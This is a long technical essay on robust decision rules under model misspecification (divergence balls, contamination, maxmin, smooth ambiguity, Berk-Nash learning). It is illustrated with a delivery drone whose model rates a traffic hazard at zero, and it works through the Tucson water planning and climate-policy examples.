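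After about 190 quiet rounds, the ball becomes too small to reach 0.01, and the Burg agent takes the risk. *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs for Data-Driven Optimization* (2016), a version of the same paper, presents this shrinking as an advantage, since the robust rule comes to behave like the ordinary one as data accumulate. That is an advantage if the data come from the conditions in which the agent will act. But a drone that made its 190 test landings on a closed road would lose its caution just as fast, even if it will later land on open roads.

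### Total variation and contamination

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. It's the easiest of these distances to work with. A ball of radius *r* around the reference model contains every model whose probability for each event is within *r* of the reference model's.

For the agent at zero, the adversary moves *r* of the probability from the quiet outcome to the hazard. The risky action then scores

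(1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × (−99) = 1 − 100*r*,

and the agent turns cautious once *r* exceeds 0.01. At *r* = 0.05 the score is −4, the action's true expected value. If the model starts the hazard at *q* instead, the score is 1 − 100(*q* + *r*). Hansen and Sargent's penalty multiplies the odds of a hazard, whereas a total variation ball adds the same amount wherever the hazard starts.

The designers have to use a radius here rather than a penalty. Suppose they penalize the adversary θ per unit of total variation. Each unit of probability it moves to the hazard lowers the expected utility by 100, so it moves all of the probability if θ is below 100 and none if θ is above 100. The agent therefore either behaves as if the hazard were certain or trusts its model completely.

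Contamination gives the same threshold by a different route. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 modelled messy data as a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary one. In a decision rule, the reference model gets weight 1 − ε and any model whatever gets weight ε. The adversary spends its share on the worst outcome, so the score is

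(1 − ε) × (expected utility under the reference model) + ε × (utility of the worst outcome).

For the agent that rates the hazard at zero, this is (1 − ε) − 99ε = 1 − 100ε, so the agent chooses the safe action once ε exceeds 0.01.

The two rules differ when the action has several good outcomes, because contamination shrinks all the reference probabilities in proportion, while a total variation adversary takes probability from the best outcome first. Suppose the risky action has a 0.1 chance of yielding utility 10 and otherwise yields 0, and the model still gives the hazard zero probability. With each rule's parameter set to 0.01, contamination gives a score of 0 and total variation gives −0.09. The difference is small, and contamination is more practical because it needs only the model's expected utility for each action and the worst utility that could follow. Designers who can't edit the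 model could still compute the score outside it, as long as they know the worst that each action can do.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure popular in finance, looks similar but can't add a hazard the model rates at zero. It averages the utility over the worst part of the reference model's distribution. Using the worst 5% is equivalent to letting the adversary multiply any probability by up to 20. An agent whose model puts the hazard at 0.001 then acts as if it were 0.02, scores the risky action at −1 and declines it. If the model puts the hazard at zero, multiplying leaves it at zero, and the agent still scores the action at 1. Love and Bayraksan treat contamination as the reverse of CVaR, in that CVaR limits how far the adversary may raise a probability relative to the reference model, while contamination limits how far it may lower one. Under contamination, the adversary can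 therefore raise a zero probability as far as its share allows.

### Moving probability a certain distance

Total variation treats all outcomes as equally far apart. In the drone's model, shifting some probability to a car position a metre away uses as much of the budget as shifting it to one a kilometre away. A Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the probability moves. It is the least work needed to turn one model's distribution over outcomes into another's, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If every two different outcomes are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

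*Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) uses such balls for decisions where the true distribution is known only through a finite set of training data. The adversary can move the observations to places where none were recorded, but whether it can reach a hazard depends on how far away the hazard is.

Suppose the drone's records always show the nearest car 40 metres from the landing spot, and harm occurs if a car is on the spot. The adversary needs a budget of 0.4 metres to give that harm a probability of 0.01, because it has to move 1% of the probability by 40 metres. With a budget of 1 metre, it can raise the probability to 0.025, so the risky action scores −1.5 and the drone stays away. If the nearest recorded car were always 200 metres away, the adversary could raise the probability only to 0.005 with the same budget,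 and the drone would land. This dependence on distance is often sensible, because regular traffic 40 metres from a landing spot is more worrying than regular traffic 200 metres away.

When the model records more than one kind of quantity, the distance scale requires a conversion rate between them, which the records don't determine. Suppose the model also records the temperature of the battery, which catches fire at 60 degrees above its usual reading. If one degree counts as one metre, a budget of 0.6 is enough to give the fire a probability of 0.01, so a budget of 1 covers it. If one degree counts as ten metres, the same probability requires a budget of 6, so an agent with a budget of 1 ignores the fire.

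The designers also choose the set of outcomes among which probability may move. If they assume that a barrier keeps every car at least 5 metres from the spot, the adversary can't put a car there with any budget, even if the designers are wrong about the barrier. Making the set as large as possible can instead make the rule far too pessimistic. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the distance moved, while the budget used grows only in proportion to the distance. The adversary can then move a tiny amount of probability very far, and the worst case has no lower limit. Every action exposed to that harm therefore scores minus infinity, even with a very small budget.

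### Imaginary catastrophes

A rule that can add probability to a hazard the model wrongly rates at zero will also add it to a hazard the model rightly rates at zero. Suppose the drone can land on the highway or on a doorstep, and its model values each delivery at 1. The model also lists two hazards, each worth −99. It wrongly gives zero probability to traffic on the highway, and rightly gives zero probability to the doorstep collapsing onto somebody underneath. Under a total variation ball of radius *r*, both options score 1 − 100*r*. The drone therefore refuses both at *r* = 0.02 and is willing to land on either below 0.01, and no radius makes it refuse the highway while accepting the doorstep.

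The result is worse if the imaginary catastrophe is larger than the real one. Love and Bayraksan prove that only the scenario with the largest loss can pop, that is, rise from zero probability, and the size of that loss determines how far popping lowers an option's score. Suppose the imaginary collapse destroys the whole house, for a value of −9,999. At *r* = 0.005 the doorstep scores 1 − 10,000 × 0.005, or −49, the highway scores 0.5, and staying at home scores 0. The drone therefore flies to the highway, whose true value is −4, and avoids the doorstep, whose true value is 1. An expected-utility agent would be indifferent between the two. Capping losses at −99 stops the rule from preferring the highway, but the two destinations then tie.

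Relative entropy keeps every zero probability at zero, which is right for the doorstep and wrong for the highway. The rule's inputs are the reference probabilities and the utilities, and these are identical for a true zero and a mistaken one with the same stakes, so telling them apart requires more information. A Wasserstein ball adds distances between outcomes, which help if the real hazard lies closer to the records than the imaginary one does. Love and Bayraksan's advice relies instead on experts, who draw up the list of scenarios and include an unobserved one only if they have a reason. This answers much of the objection where people write the list, but a trained agent's list is an unscreened set of whatever outcomes its model happens to represent.

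### When the safe action is exposed too

So far the model has correctly valued the safe action at 0 whatever happens. Pessimism moves the agent towards that action because the adversary can't lower its value.

Suppose the adversary may attach the catastrophe to either action. The model gives the hazard probability zero under both, and the agent distrusts both predictions equally. For the safe action, the adversary moves probability *r* from the outcome worth 0 to the one worth −99, so the action scores −99*r*. The risky action still scores 1 − 100*r*.

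| Radius *r* | Risky action | Safe action if nothing can harm it | Safe action if the hazard can strike there too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.495 |
| 0.02 | −1 | 0 | −1.98 |
| 0.05 | −4 | 0 | −4.95 |
| 0.5 | −49 | 0 | −49.5 |

The risky action scores 1 − *r* higher than the exposed safe action, so the agent takes the risk at every radius below 1. At *r* = 1, where the rule becomes Wald's, it is indifferent. The adversary does the same damage whichever action the agent takes, so the damage cancels and leaves only the risky action's modelled advantage, reduced to 1 − *r*. Contamination gives the same two scores with ε in place of *r*.

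An agent like this can look very pessimistic and still have no reason to prefer the action that its designers call safe. At *r* = 0.5, it expects to lose about 49 whichever action it takes, and it would give up a lot for a third option that the adversary couldn't reach. Pessimism makes the agent cautious only if its model already shows which action avoids the hazard.

The designers can restore caution by letting the agent distrust its model more about one action than about the other. Give the risky action a radius of *r* and the safe action a smaller radius of *s*. The agent then plays safe when −99*s* is greater than 1 − 100*r*, which means when

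*r* > 0.01 + 0.99*s*.

If *s* is 0.05, for instance, *r* has to exceed 0.0595. To set the two radii this way, a designer must already know which action deserves more suspicion, but doesn't need to know why.

The difference can come from the agent's records. Suppose the drone has stayed on its pad 10,000 times and landed on a highway 20 times, all without an accident. If each action gets its own Burg ball, with a radius set by the number of observations as in Love and Bayraksan, the adversary can raise the hazard's probability to about 0.0002 on the pad and 0.092 on the highway. The pad then scores −0.02 and the highway −8.2, so the drone stays on the pad because it has done so more often. This approach fails if the dangerous action is the more familiar one, or if the agent practised where the danger was absent.

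### Hazards the model has no outcome for

All these rules move probability around within a given set of outcomes. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe the most pessimistic of them, classical robust optimization, as ignoring everything about the distribution except its support (the range of possible values). A planner who uses it discards every probability but still considers only the outcomes in that range.

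A water-supply plan for Tucson, Arizona, shows how much can depend on which scenarios are listed. In *A Data-Driven Method for Robust Water Allocation under Uncertainty*, Love and Bayraksan planned the supply of a growing part of the city up to 2050. They built 192 scenarios by combining two population forecasts, two levels of supply from the Colorado River, two forecasts of water use per person, six climate models and four paths for greenhouse gases. All 192 had positive reference probabilities, so none could be popped, but some were suppressed under one of the distances. An adversary limited by modified chi-square gave zero probability to the scenarios with low population growth and steadily falling use per person, while adversaries limited by relative entropy or Burg entropy kept all 192. The choice of distance still hardly changed the worst-case cost for the existing system. At any given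 confidence level, the three costs were within 1% of one another, all just under or around $300 million.

That list contained only one possible cut in the river supply, 10%, which the state's water department considered the largest realistic cut by 2050. A later version, *Data-Driven Water Allocation under Climate Uncertainty* (Love, Park and Bayraksan, 2018), took the sizes of its cuts from the 2007 guidelines for sharing the river in a drought, which set three levels, all above 10%: 11.43%, 14.29% and 17.14%. Under any distance, an adversary working from the earlier list could have made the 10% cut as likely as its budget allowed, but it could not have added a 17% cut.

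The obvious repair is to add a catch-all outcome, "something else happens", to the list. The designers then have to give it a probability and a utility without knowing what it is. In the running decision, let the catch-all have probability δ and utility *c* under the risky action. The action's expected utility is then (1 − δ) + δ*c*, so with δ at 0.05, the agent declines if *c* is below −19. An ordinary expected-utility agent is therefore cautious without an adversary if the catch-all has a positive probability and a bad enough utility. If the catch-all's probability is zero, a rule that pops can make it positive, but somebody still has to choose the utility.

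The cost assigned to a hazard can determine the decision. The Tucson model prices every water shortage at $800 per acre-foot and doesn't describe what people suffer or do during one. At that price, a satellite wastewater plant doesn't save enough to cover its cost. Love and Bayraksan calculate that it would break even at $2,250, so somebody who thought shortages did three times as much harm as the model assumes would build the plant without changing any probability.

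In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, a rule for how a rational person should revise her beliefs when she discovers an outcome she hadn't thought of. She takes the new outcome's probability from the old outcomes in proportion, so the ratios among the old ones stay the same. (Ordinary Bayesian updating also keeps ratios, but it rules possibilities out.) If a model gives "delivered" 0.99 and "not delivered" 0.01, and the person now adds "a car hits the drone" at 0.05, the old figures become 0.9405 and 0.0095, still 99 to 1. The rule doesn't specify how to choose the 0.05.

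An agent that discovers hazards by running into them makes this revision only after the first accident. The revision also suits wholly new outcomes better than outcomes the agent previously counted under an existing category. The drone used to count a pizza that landed in traffic as delivered, so the probability of landing in traffic should come out of "delivered" alone, and "not delivered" should stay at 0.01.

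Karni and Vierø's later theory (2017) covers awareness of unawareness, in which a person expects that she may meet something she can't yet describe. She assigns a probability to this and a utility to the unknown consequence, which may be low if she dreads surprises or high if she enjoys them. The theory derives both numbers from her choices, much as Savage derived beliefs and utilities from choices among known outcomes. This is a reasonable foundation for a person who already has an attitude to the unknown. The drone has no such attitude until its designers supply one, and inferring one from its existing choices would only reproduce its existing confidence.

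A catch-all can also fail to change the drone's choice. If "something else" is equally likely and bad on the highway, on the doorstep and on the home pad, it lowers all three values by nearly the same amount, and the drone flies to the highway as readily as to the doorstep. For the drone to prefer the doorstep, the designers must make the catch-all more likely or worse on the highway. They can do that without naming traffic, for example by marking every landing site that no person has inspected as riskier, but the drone's model must then represent whether a person has inspected the site.

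## Rules that heed the worst of several models

Designers who can't edit the agent's model may still be able to add a second one. Suppose that in the running example, the agent's own model assigns the hazard a probability of zero, and the designers write a warning model that assigns it 0.05. The risky action is worth 1 under the first model and −4 under the second, so the agent's choice depends on how its rule combines the two values.

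A Bayesian agent averages over the models. If the warning model has weight *w*, the average probability of the hazard is 0.05*w* and the risky action is worth 1 − 5*w*, so the agent is cautious only if *w* is above 0.2. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule uses no weights. It values the risky action at its lowest expected value under any model, here −4, so the agent plays safe whenever the set includes the warning model.

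A second model can also make the drone refuse the highway and accept the doorstep, which the total variation ball couldn't do. A warning model that assigns probability 0.05 to traffic and zero to the collapse lowers the highway's score to −4 and leaves the doorstep's at 1, so the drone flies to the doorstep. The agent now uses what the designers know about this particular error instead of distrusting its model in general.

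### What the maxmin axioms require

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from conditions on choices, as Savage had done for expected utility. Two of their conditions replace Savage's stricter consistency requirement.

One condition, uncertainty aversion, requires an agent that is indifferent between two uncertain options to like a random mixture of them at least as much as either. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a worst-case chance of zero, because all 60 unknown balls might be the other colour. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a chance of exactly one in three, whatever the split between black and yellow. A maxmin agent that thinks every split possible therefore prefers the coin toss to either bet.

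The other condition is certainty independence. An agent that prefers a sure payoff to a gamble must still prefer it when a lottery gives only a one-in-ten chance of facing the chosen option and otherwise pays the same fixed amount. In effect, shrinking the stakes can't change the choice. Maxmin agents satisfy this condition, but agents using Hansen and Sargent's relative-entropy penalty don't. With θ at 20 and the hazard at 0.001, the risky action scores −1.75 and the agent refuses it. If the designers divide both payoffs by ten, to 0.1 and −9.9, the action scores about 0.09 and the agent accepts it, because its doubt about the model matters less when less is at stake.

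This difference separates agents that trust their list of models from agents that doubt the whole list. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, within their framework, an agent whose choices satisfy certainty independence must be a maxmin agent that considers only the models on its list and mixtures of them. An agent that doubts the whole list has to satisfy a weaker condition, under which changing the odds can reverse a preference but changing the fixed amount can't.

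### Between the average and the worst case

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, value it for separating an agent's beliefs from its attitude to uncertainty. The weights on the models represent how unsure the agent is, and a curved function represents how much it dislikes being unsure. The agent calculates an action's expected utility under each model, applies the function to the results, and then averages them using the weights. The curve makes models in which the action does badly count for more than their weights alone would.

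If the function is exponential, the score of an action with expected utility *U*ⱼ under model *j*, which has weight *w*ⱼ, is

−ξ ln Σ *w*ⱼ exp(−*U*ⱼ/ξ).

This is the formula for the relative-entropy penalty with models in place of outcomes. Hansen and Sargent derive it from an adversary who changes the weights on the models and incurs a penalty of ξ per unit of relative entropy. The rule approaches Bayesian averaging as ξ grows and maxmin as ξ shrinks.

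In the running decision, the risky action's score falls below zero when the warning model's weight exceeds

(1 − exp(−1/ξ)) / (exp(4/ξ) − exp(−1/ξ)).

| Rule | Weight the warning model needs |
|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 0.2 |
| Smooth, ξ = 5 | 0.13 |
| Smooth, ξ = 2 | 0.058 |
| Smooth, ξ = 1 | 0.012 |
| Smooth, ξ = 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| Maxmin | none, if it is in the set |

Under the smooth rule, an action's score depends on disagreement between models as well as on the average probability of the hazard. If the warning model has a weight of 0.1, the average probability is 0.005. With ξ at 1, the risky action scores −1.76 and the agent declines it. An agent with the same ξ and a single model that gives the hazard a probability of 0.005 scores the action at 0.5 and takes it.

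If the warning model's weight is exactly zero, it has no effect at any ξ, so zero weights on models cause the same problem that zero probabilities on outcomes did. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that a version of the smooth rule approaches the worst case as ξ shrinks, but they assume that every model on the list has nonzero weight.

Van Oosten and Wang prove that averaging CVaR across models makes an agent look safer as its models disagree more. CVaR is a model's average utility over its worst outcomes, and a designer might use it in place of expected utility to make the agent more cautious. For example, an agent might give a weight of 0.995 to a model that rules out the hazard and 0.005 to a model in which the hazard is certain. Averaged over the worst 5% of outcomes, the risky action is worth 1 under the first model and −99 under the second. The weighted average is 0.5, so the agent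 takes the risk. If the agent merges the models before computing CVaR, the hazard has a probability of 0.005 and makes up a tenth of the worst 5%, so the action scores −9. Van Oosten and Wang point out that a bank allowed to average CVaR across models could reduce its capital requirement by claiming to be very unsure.

### Doubt about every model on the list

Suppose the designers' warning model also underrates the hazard, giving it a probability of 0.001. The risky action's lowest expected utility is then 0.9, and the maxmin agent takes it.

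Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues deal with this problem through a criterion that also accounts for models not on the list. They compare the true model to the Arabian phoenix in an opera libretto, which everyone says exists and nobody can find. They call the models on the list structured, because each has a scientific or other substantive motivation, and all other probability distributions over the same states unstructured.

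Write *Q* for the set of structured models and *c*(*p*, *q*) for the distance of a distribution *p* from a structured model *q*. An action's score is the smallest value, over all distributions *p*, of

(expected utility under *p*) + (smallest *c*(*p*, *q*) for any *q* in *Q*).

This rule is an example of what economists call variational preferences, in which an adversary may use any model but incurs a penalty that varies with the model. Here, the adversary can use any structured model (any model in *Q*) without penalty. If the penalty is infinite for every model outside *Q*, the rule is maxmin. If *Q* contains only one model and the distance is θ times relative entropy, the rule is Hansen and Sargent's.

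With relative entropy, the agent computes −θ ln E[exp(−*u*/θ)] under each structured model and takes the lowest result. If one model puts the hazard at zero and another puts it at 0.001, the risky action scores 1 under the first and −1.75 under the second at θ = 20, so the agent plays safe where the maxmin agent took the risk. The warning model's probability therefore doesn't have to be accurate, but it must be high enough for the penalty to make the agent play safe. One in a million would be too low at θ = 20.

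The criterion follows from axioms that link two rankings. The first places one option above another only if that order holds under every structured model, with its allowance for error, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second determines what the decision maker does and must rank every pair. Under an axiom called caution, she takes a sure option over an uncertain one unless the first ranking places the uncertain option at least as high. In the running decision, the safe action has a sure payoff of 0, so she rejects the risky action if its score is below zero under even one model. The axiom gives no such protection when the hazard can also strike the safe action, because neither option is then sure.

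Doubt of this kind doesn't overturn a ranking shared by all the structured models, at least for simple bets. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, for penalties built from relative entropy and similar divergences, if every structured model makes one event at least as likely as another, the agent is at least as willing to bet on it. Landing on the highway is a bet that there is no traffic, and landing on the doorstep is a bet that it won't collapse. If every model assigns traffic a probability of 0.001 and a collapse 0.002, the agent never prefers the doorstep, even if the true probabilities are 0.05 and zero. This holds whatever θ is, since a low θ can only make the agent refuse both landings.

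### Hazards that every model rates at zero

Suppose the agent has a hundred structured models that differ about the weather, the battery and the route, but all give the hazard zero probability. With a relative-entropy penalty, the risky action scores 1 under each of them, as it did under a single such model. The lowest score is therefore also 1, and the agent takes the risk at every θ.

The cause is an axiom as well as the choice of relative entropy. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues require the decision maker to be indifferent between two options if they give the same result with probability one under every structured model. When all her models rule out the hazard, this axiom makes her indifferent between the risky action and a sure payoff of 1. Since she prefers a sure 1 to the safe action's sure 0, she must prefer the risky action to the safe one.

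In the 2021 preprint of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove the result in general form. For the preferences they study, the axiom holds exactly when every distribution with a finite penalty assigns probability zero to each event to which all the structured models assign probability zero. No choice of distance avoids this restriction while the axiom holds. If at least one structured model gives the hazard a positive probability, the restriction no longer applies to the hazard, because the adversary can start from that model.

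In the published version, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that without the axiom, the penalty only has to measure some statistical distance. A penalty based on total variation would then qualify. It would let the adversary add the hazard, but it would also bring back the imaginary catastrophes.

An agent that obeys the axiom respects the structured models, which is reasonable if a scientist chose them and had grounds for every zero probability. The paper quotes the statistician George Box's warning that it is "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". The agent can be as cautious as its designers like about minor errors in its models, but it can't consider a serious hazard that none of them allows.

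### Degrees of caution in climate policy

The drone either lands or stays away, but many precautions, such as cuts in emissions, can be larger or smaller. Tipping points, at which warming sets off an abrupt and lasting change, are a natural case for these rules because the estimated probability of one may differ between climate models.

An invented example shows how far each rule moves such a policy. A government cuts a share *a* of its emissions at a cost of 10*a*². Crossing the tipping point costs 100 and has probability *k*(1 − *a*), where *k* is 0.02 in a mild model and 0.10 in a severe one. If the government trusted one model completely, it would cut a share of 5*k*, which is 10% under the mild model and 50% under the severe one. Suppose instead that it gives the two models equal weight.

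| Rule | Weight on the severe model after adjustment | Emissions cut |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | 0.5 | 30% |
| Smooth, ξ = 5 | 0.73 | 39% |
| Maxmin | 1 | 50% |
| Worst model with relative-entropy penalty, θ = 100 | 1 | 84% |

The smooth and maxmin rules can't give a larger cut than the severe model alone would. The last rule does because it also allows for error in the severe model. Under the resulting policy, the chance of tipping is about 0.016 in the severe model, and the adversary raises this to about 0.043. If *k* is zero in both models, all four rules give a cut of zero.

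The table also shows why a rule's pessimism is hard to judge from the policy alone. The smooth rule moves 23 percentage points of weight to the severe model but adds only nine points to the cut, because the cost of cutting rises steeply. Designers who checked only the policy might think the agent had barely changed its view of the danger.

In practice, the worst case can vary with circumstances. *Structured Uncertainty and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2019) describes a macroeconomic model in which an investor is unsure how long changes in growth last. Compared with the baseline, the investor's worst-case model makes slow growth last longer and fast growth fade sooner. No single fixed adjustment to the persistence of growth would produce both effects.

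### One absurd model

Critics of maxmin usually object that one absurd model can determine the agent's choice. If somebody adds a model in which every landing ends in disaster, the drone stops delivering pizzas. An absurd model can also make the agent reckless. Suppose the added model instead makes the hazard certain if the drone stays on its pad and impossible on the highway. Staying on the pad now has a worst-case score of −99, while the highway's is still −4 because of the warning model, so the drone flies to the highway.

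The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1952 that a worst-case rule is reasonable only if the prior that makes it optimal is reasonable too, and Hansen and Sargent adopt this test. In the decision with one warning model, playing safe is optimal for a Bayesian who gives that model a weight of at least 0.2. Someone who finds 0.2 believable should therefore accept the maxmin agent's choice, while someone who gives the warning model a weight of 0.001 should find it overcautious. The crank model fails the test. If the warning model has a weight of 0.25, flying to the highway is optimal only for someone who gives the crank model a weight of at least 0.0025.

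One reply is to use evidence to narrow the set of models. Suppose a model is dropped if it makes the agent's records less than a hundredth as likely as the best-fitting model does. A single quiet day on the pad removes the crank model, under which a quiet day was impossible. But after 90 quiet landings the rule also removes the warning model, because 0.95⁹⁰ is just below 0.01. As with the shrinking Burg ball, this is a mistake if the landings were on a closed road. Several of the learning agents discussed later narrow their sets with evidence and face a version of this problem.

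The other reply is to keep every model but weight it by plausibility. The smooth rule does this, but it gives less protection than it seems to because its exponential function can overwhelm a tiny weight. If the crank model has a probability of one in a million and the warning model 0.25, then at ξ = 1 staying on the pad scores about −85 and the highway about −2.6, so the drone still goes to the highway because of the crank model. At ξ = 20, the pad scores −0.003 and the highway about −0.4, so the drone stays on the pad. If the designers lower ξ to give a doubtful warning more influence, they also give more to a ridiculous one, especially if the ridiculous one predicts a larger loss.

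Van Oosten and Wang build a set of models from the weights, which can avoid this. One simple version lets the adversary multiply the weight of any model, or group of models, by at most five. A warning model with a weight of 0.05 can then rise to 0.25, which raises the hazard's probability to 0.0125 and gives the risky action a score of −0.25. The crank model's weight rises only to five in a million, which lowers the pad's score by 0.0005. A larger multiplier makes the agent more averse to ambiguity. The agent updates the weights on new evidence by Bayes' rule. But if one model has all the weight, the set contains only that model and the agent maximises expected utility. Van Oosten and Wang therefore treat misspecification separately, with a relative-entropy adjustment.

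Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest that, if every model is wrong, a model's weight can be read as the probability that it is the closest of the available models to the truth. Anyone who knows the hazard is possible would then give very little weight to a model that rules it out. If the hazard's true probability is 0.05, the relative entropy of the truth is infinite with respect to that model but about 0.49 with respect to a model that puts the probability at 0.5, so the tenfold exaggeration is the better approximation by this measure. The agent can't use this comparison to set its own weights because it doesn't know the true probability.

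Absurd models can also enter a set for technical reasons. A maxmin agent may want to abandon today's plan tomorrow, even if nothing unforeseen happens, because a different model has become the worst one. Hansen and Sargent describe a repair by Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, who add models until the agent's plans are consistent over time. In a repeated version of the running decision, they would add every possible sequence of the two original models, with the hazard at 0.05 on some days and zero on others. Hansen and Sargent object that perhaps nobody believes the added models. If the original set includes everything within some relative entropy of a structured model, the repair adds so many implausible models that the worst case becomes useless. They prefer a penalty, which keeps plans consistent without these additions. Even the enlarged set respects absolute continuity over finite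 periods, so none of its models gives any probability to a hazard that every structured model rates at zero.

### Who supplies the warning model

Neither of the two main theories gives the agent a way to choose which models to consider. Gilboa and Schmeidler infer the set from the agent's choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues observe that this gives the set no formal link to any information about the world. If an agent always takes the risky action over a sure 0.99, the inferred set would leave out the warning. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead take the structured models as given and address only how to use them.

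An agent could generate several models, for example by training ten networks on different samples of the same records. That helps with errors that vary from sample to sample. But if no record contains an accident, all ten networks may give the hazard almost no probability, and the maxmin agent will be nearly as confident as it would be with one network.

The designers are better placed to supply a warning model because they know of the hazard. The model can be as crude as a rule that assigns traffic a probability of 0.05 on any highway and ignores everything else, since even that gives each landing site a value. The agent can then use the lower of this value and its own, so the designers don't have to open up the trained model or decide how much weight to give their rule. They still have to specify which actions the hazard affects, as with the catch-all outcome.

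Adding a model can also hurt the agent's other decisions. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, if the penalty stays the same, a larger set of structured models cannot raise the value of the agent's best option. They credit the economist Tim Christensen with the point that the penalty perhaps should change. A decision maker who has added the model she was worried about may have less reason to doubt the set, and could raise θ. In the running decision, a designer who adds a warning model at 0.05 no longer needs the entropy penalty for that hazard, since plain maxmin already gives −4.

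The same method works when the agent's model has no outcome for the hazard. The theory assumes that all models describe the same states, but the maxmin calculation needs only one expected utility per action from each model. The drone's model can include only "delivered" and "not delivered" while the warning model adds "landed in traffic", with a utility of −99. The highway still has an expected utility of 1 under the drone's model and −4 under the warning model. If no model on the list includes traffic, the drone counts the landing as a delivery under every one of them, so even the lowest expected utility does not reflect the hazard.

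## Learning agents: whether experience repairs the omission

An agent that makes the same decision many times can compare its models with what happens. Suppose the drone gives a weight of 0.9 to a model in which the probability of traffic on the highway is 0.001, and 0.1 to a model in which it is 0.05, the true value. The average probability is 0.0059, below the critical 0.01, so the drone lands there. If the first accident comes after twenty safe landings, Bayes' rule raises the true model's weight to about 0.67, and the drone stays on its pad from then on. It took an accident to correct the error, and the correction was possible only because one of the drone's models already had the true probability.

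### When every model on the list is wrong

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when none of a Bayesian's candidate models is true, nearly all the weight ends up on the one closest to the truth, as measured by the relative entropy of the truth from the model. Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of its probabilities under them. Over many observations, the logarithm of that ratio averages out to the difference between the models' relative entropies, so the odds grow exponentially in favour of the closer model.

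The model closest to the truth can still lead an agent to act badly. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out pays 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 90% and 40%. The relative entropy from the true distribution is about 0.31 for 90% and 0.08 for 40%, so the agent comes to believe 40%. It then bets on tails forever and loses an average of 0.2 a round.

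The same thing can happen with a hazard. Suppose the drone can watch the highway from its pad, so it learns every day whether a landing would have hit traffic. Its two models put the probability of this at 0.001 and 0.3, and it starts with equal weight on each. The average is about 0.15, so at first it stays on its pad. But the true probability is 0.05, which is closer in relative entropy to the low model (0.15) than to the high one (0.20). If the hazard occurs on five of the first hundred days, the low model becomes nearly 200 times as likely as the high one. At that rate the average falls below 0.01 after about 66 days, and the drone starts landing on the highway. Learning has made it less safe, even though it has seen the hazard fifty times as often as the low model predicts.

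### Hazards the agent never meets

Most agents see only the results of what they do. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk-Nash equilibrium in 2016 to describe the actions such an agent can settle on. As Lanzani defines it, the agent's action maximises expected utility for some belief concentrated on the models that best fit the data that action produces. Even these models may fit poorly. If they fit perfectly, the action is a self-confirming equilibrium, though the models can still be badly wrong about every action the agent doesn't take.

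Suppose a delivery to the doorstep is worth 1, while one to the highway is worth 0.8 if the road is clear and −99 if it isn't. The drone again gives a weight of 0.9 to a hazard of 0.001 and 0.1 to the true hazard of 0.05. It values the highway at about 0.21, so it always uses the doorstep. Although the drone considers the right model from the start, both models predict doorstep deliveries equally well, so after ten thousand of them the weights are still 0.9 and 0.1. If the doorstep is then closed for repairs, the drone compares 0.21 for the highway with 0 for staying at home, and flies to the highway, whose true value is about −4.2.

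An action can also produce data that make it look better than the alternatives. Lanzani describes a worker who can earn 1, taxed at 25%, or 2, taxed at 50% and requiring extra effort equivalent to losing 0.4. After tax and effort, the lower income is worth 0.75 and the higher one 0.6. The worker wrongly believes that the tax rate is the same at every income. While earning 2, the worker pays 50%, concludes that earning 1 would leave only 0.5, and keeps working too hard. Further tax bills don't correct the belief, because each one shows the same 50% rate.

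### Distrust that rises and falls with the evidence

Unlike the agents so far, Lanzani's agent suspects that its whole list of models is wrong, and how strongly it suspects this depends on its record. It updates the weights on its models by Bayes' rule. To score an action, it computes Hansen and Sargent's relative-entropy score under each model and averages the results with those weights. The penalty is 1/λ (lambda) per unit of relative entropy, so a larger λ means more distrust. In the earlier notation, λ equals 1/θ.

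After *t* rounds, the agent compares how probable its best model makes the record with how probable the best distribution from a much wider class makes it. The logarithm of this ratio, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), measures the total misfit. Distrust is then

λ = LLR / (*ct*),

the misfit per round divided by a constant *c* that sets how strongly the agent reacts.

Suppose a drone's only model sets the hazard at 0.001, *c* is 1, and the drone can't see the highway from its pad. The drone starts with no distrust of its model and lands on the highway. If one of the first twenty landings ends in an accident, the best-fitting distribution has a hazard of 1 in 20. The misfit is about 0.148 per round, which corresponds to a θ of 6.8. An agent with this model chooses the safe option whenever θ is below about 27.5, so the drone stays at home.

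Nothing surprising happens while the drone is on the pad, so the total misfit stays at about 2.96 as the number of rounds grows, and distrust fades. After day 81, distrust is too weak to keep the drone at home, and it returns to the highway with the same model as before.

### Cycles of caution and risk

This pattern never settles. Lanzani proves that if the share of time spent on each action converges, it converges to a mixture at which distrust is just strong enough to leave the agent indifferent between the actions it keeps using. At that mixture, with *c* at 1, the drone lands on the highway on about a quarter of all days, for an average payoff of about −1 per day. A smaller *c* makes these landings rarer but doesn't end them. With *c* at 0.1, the drone lands there on about 2.5% of days and loses about 0.1 per day.

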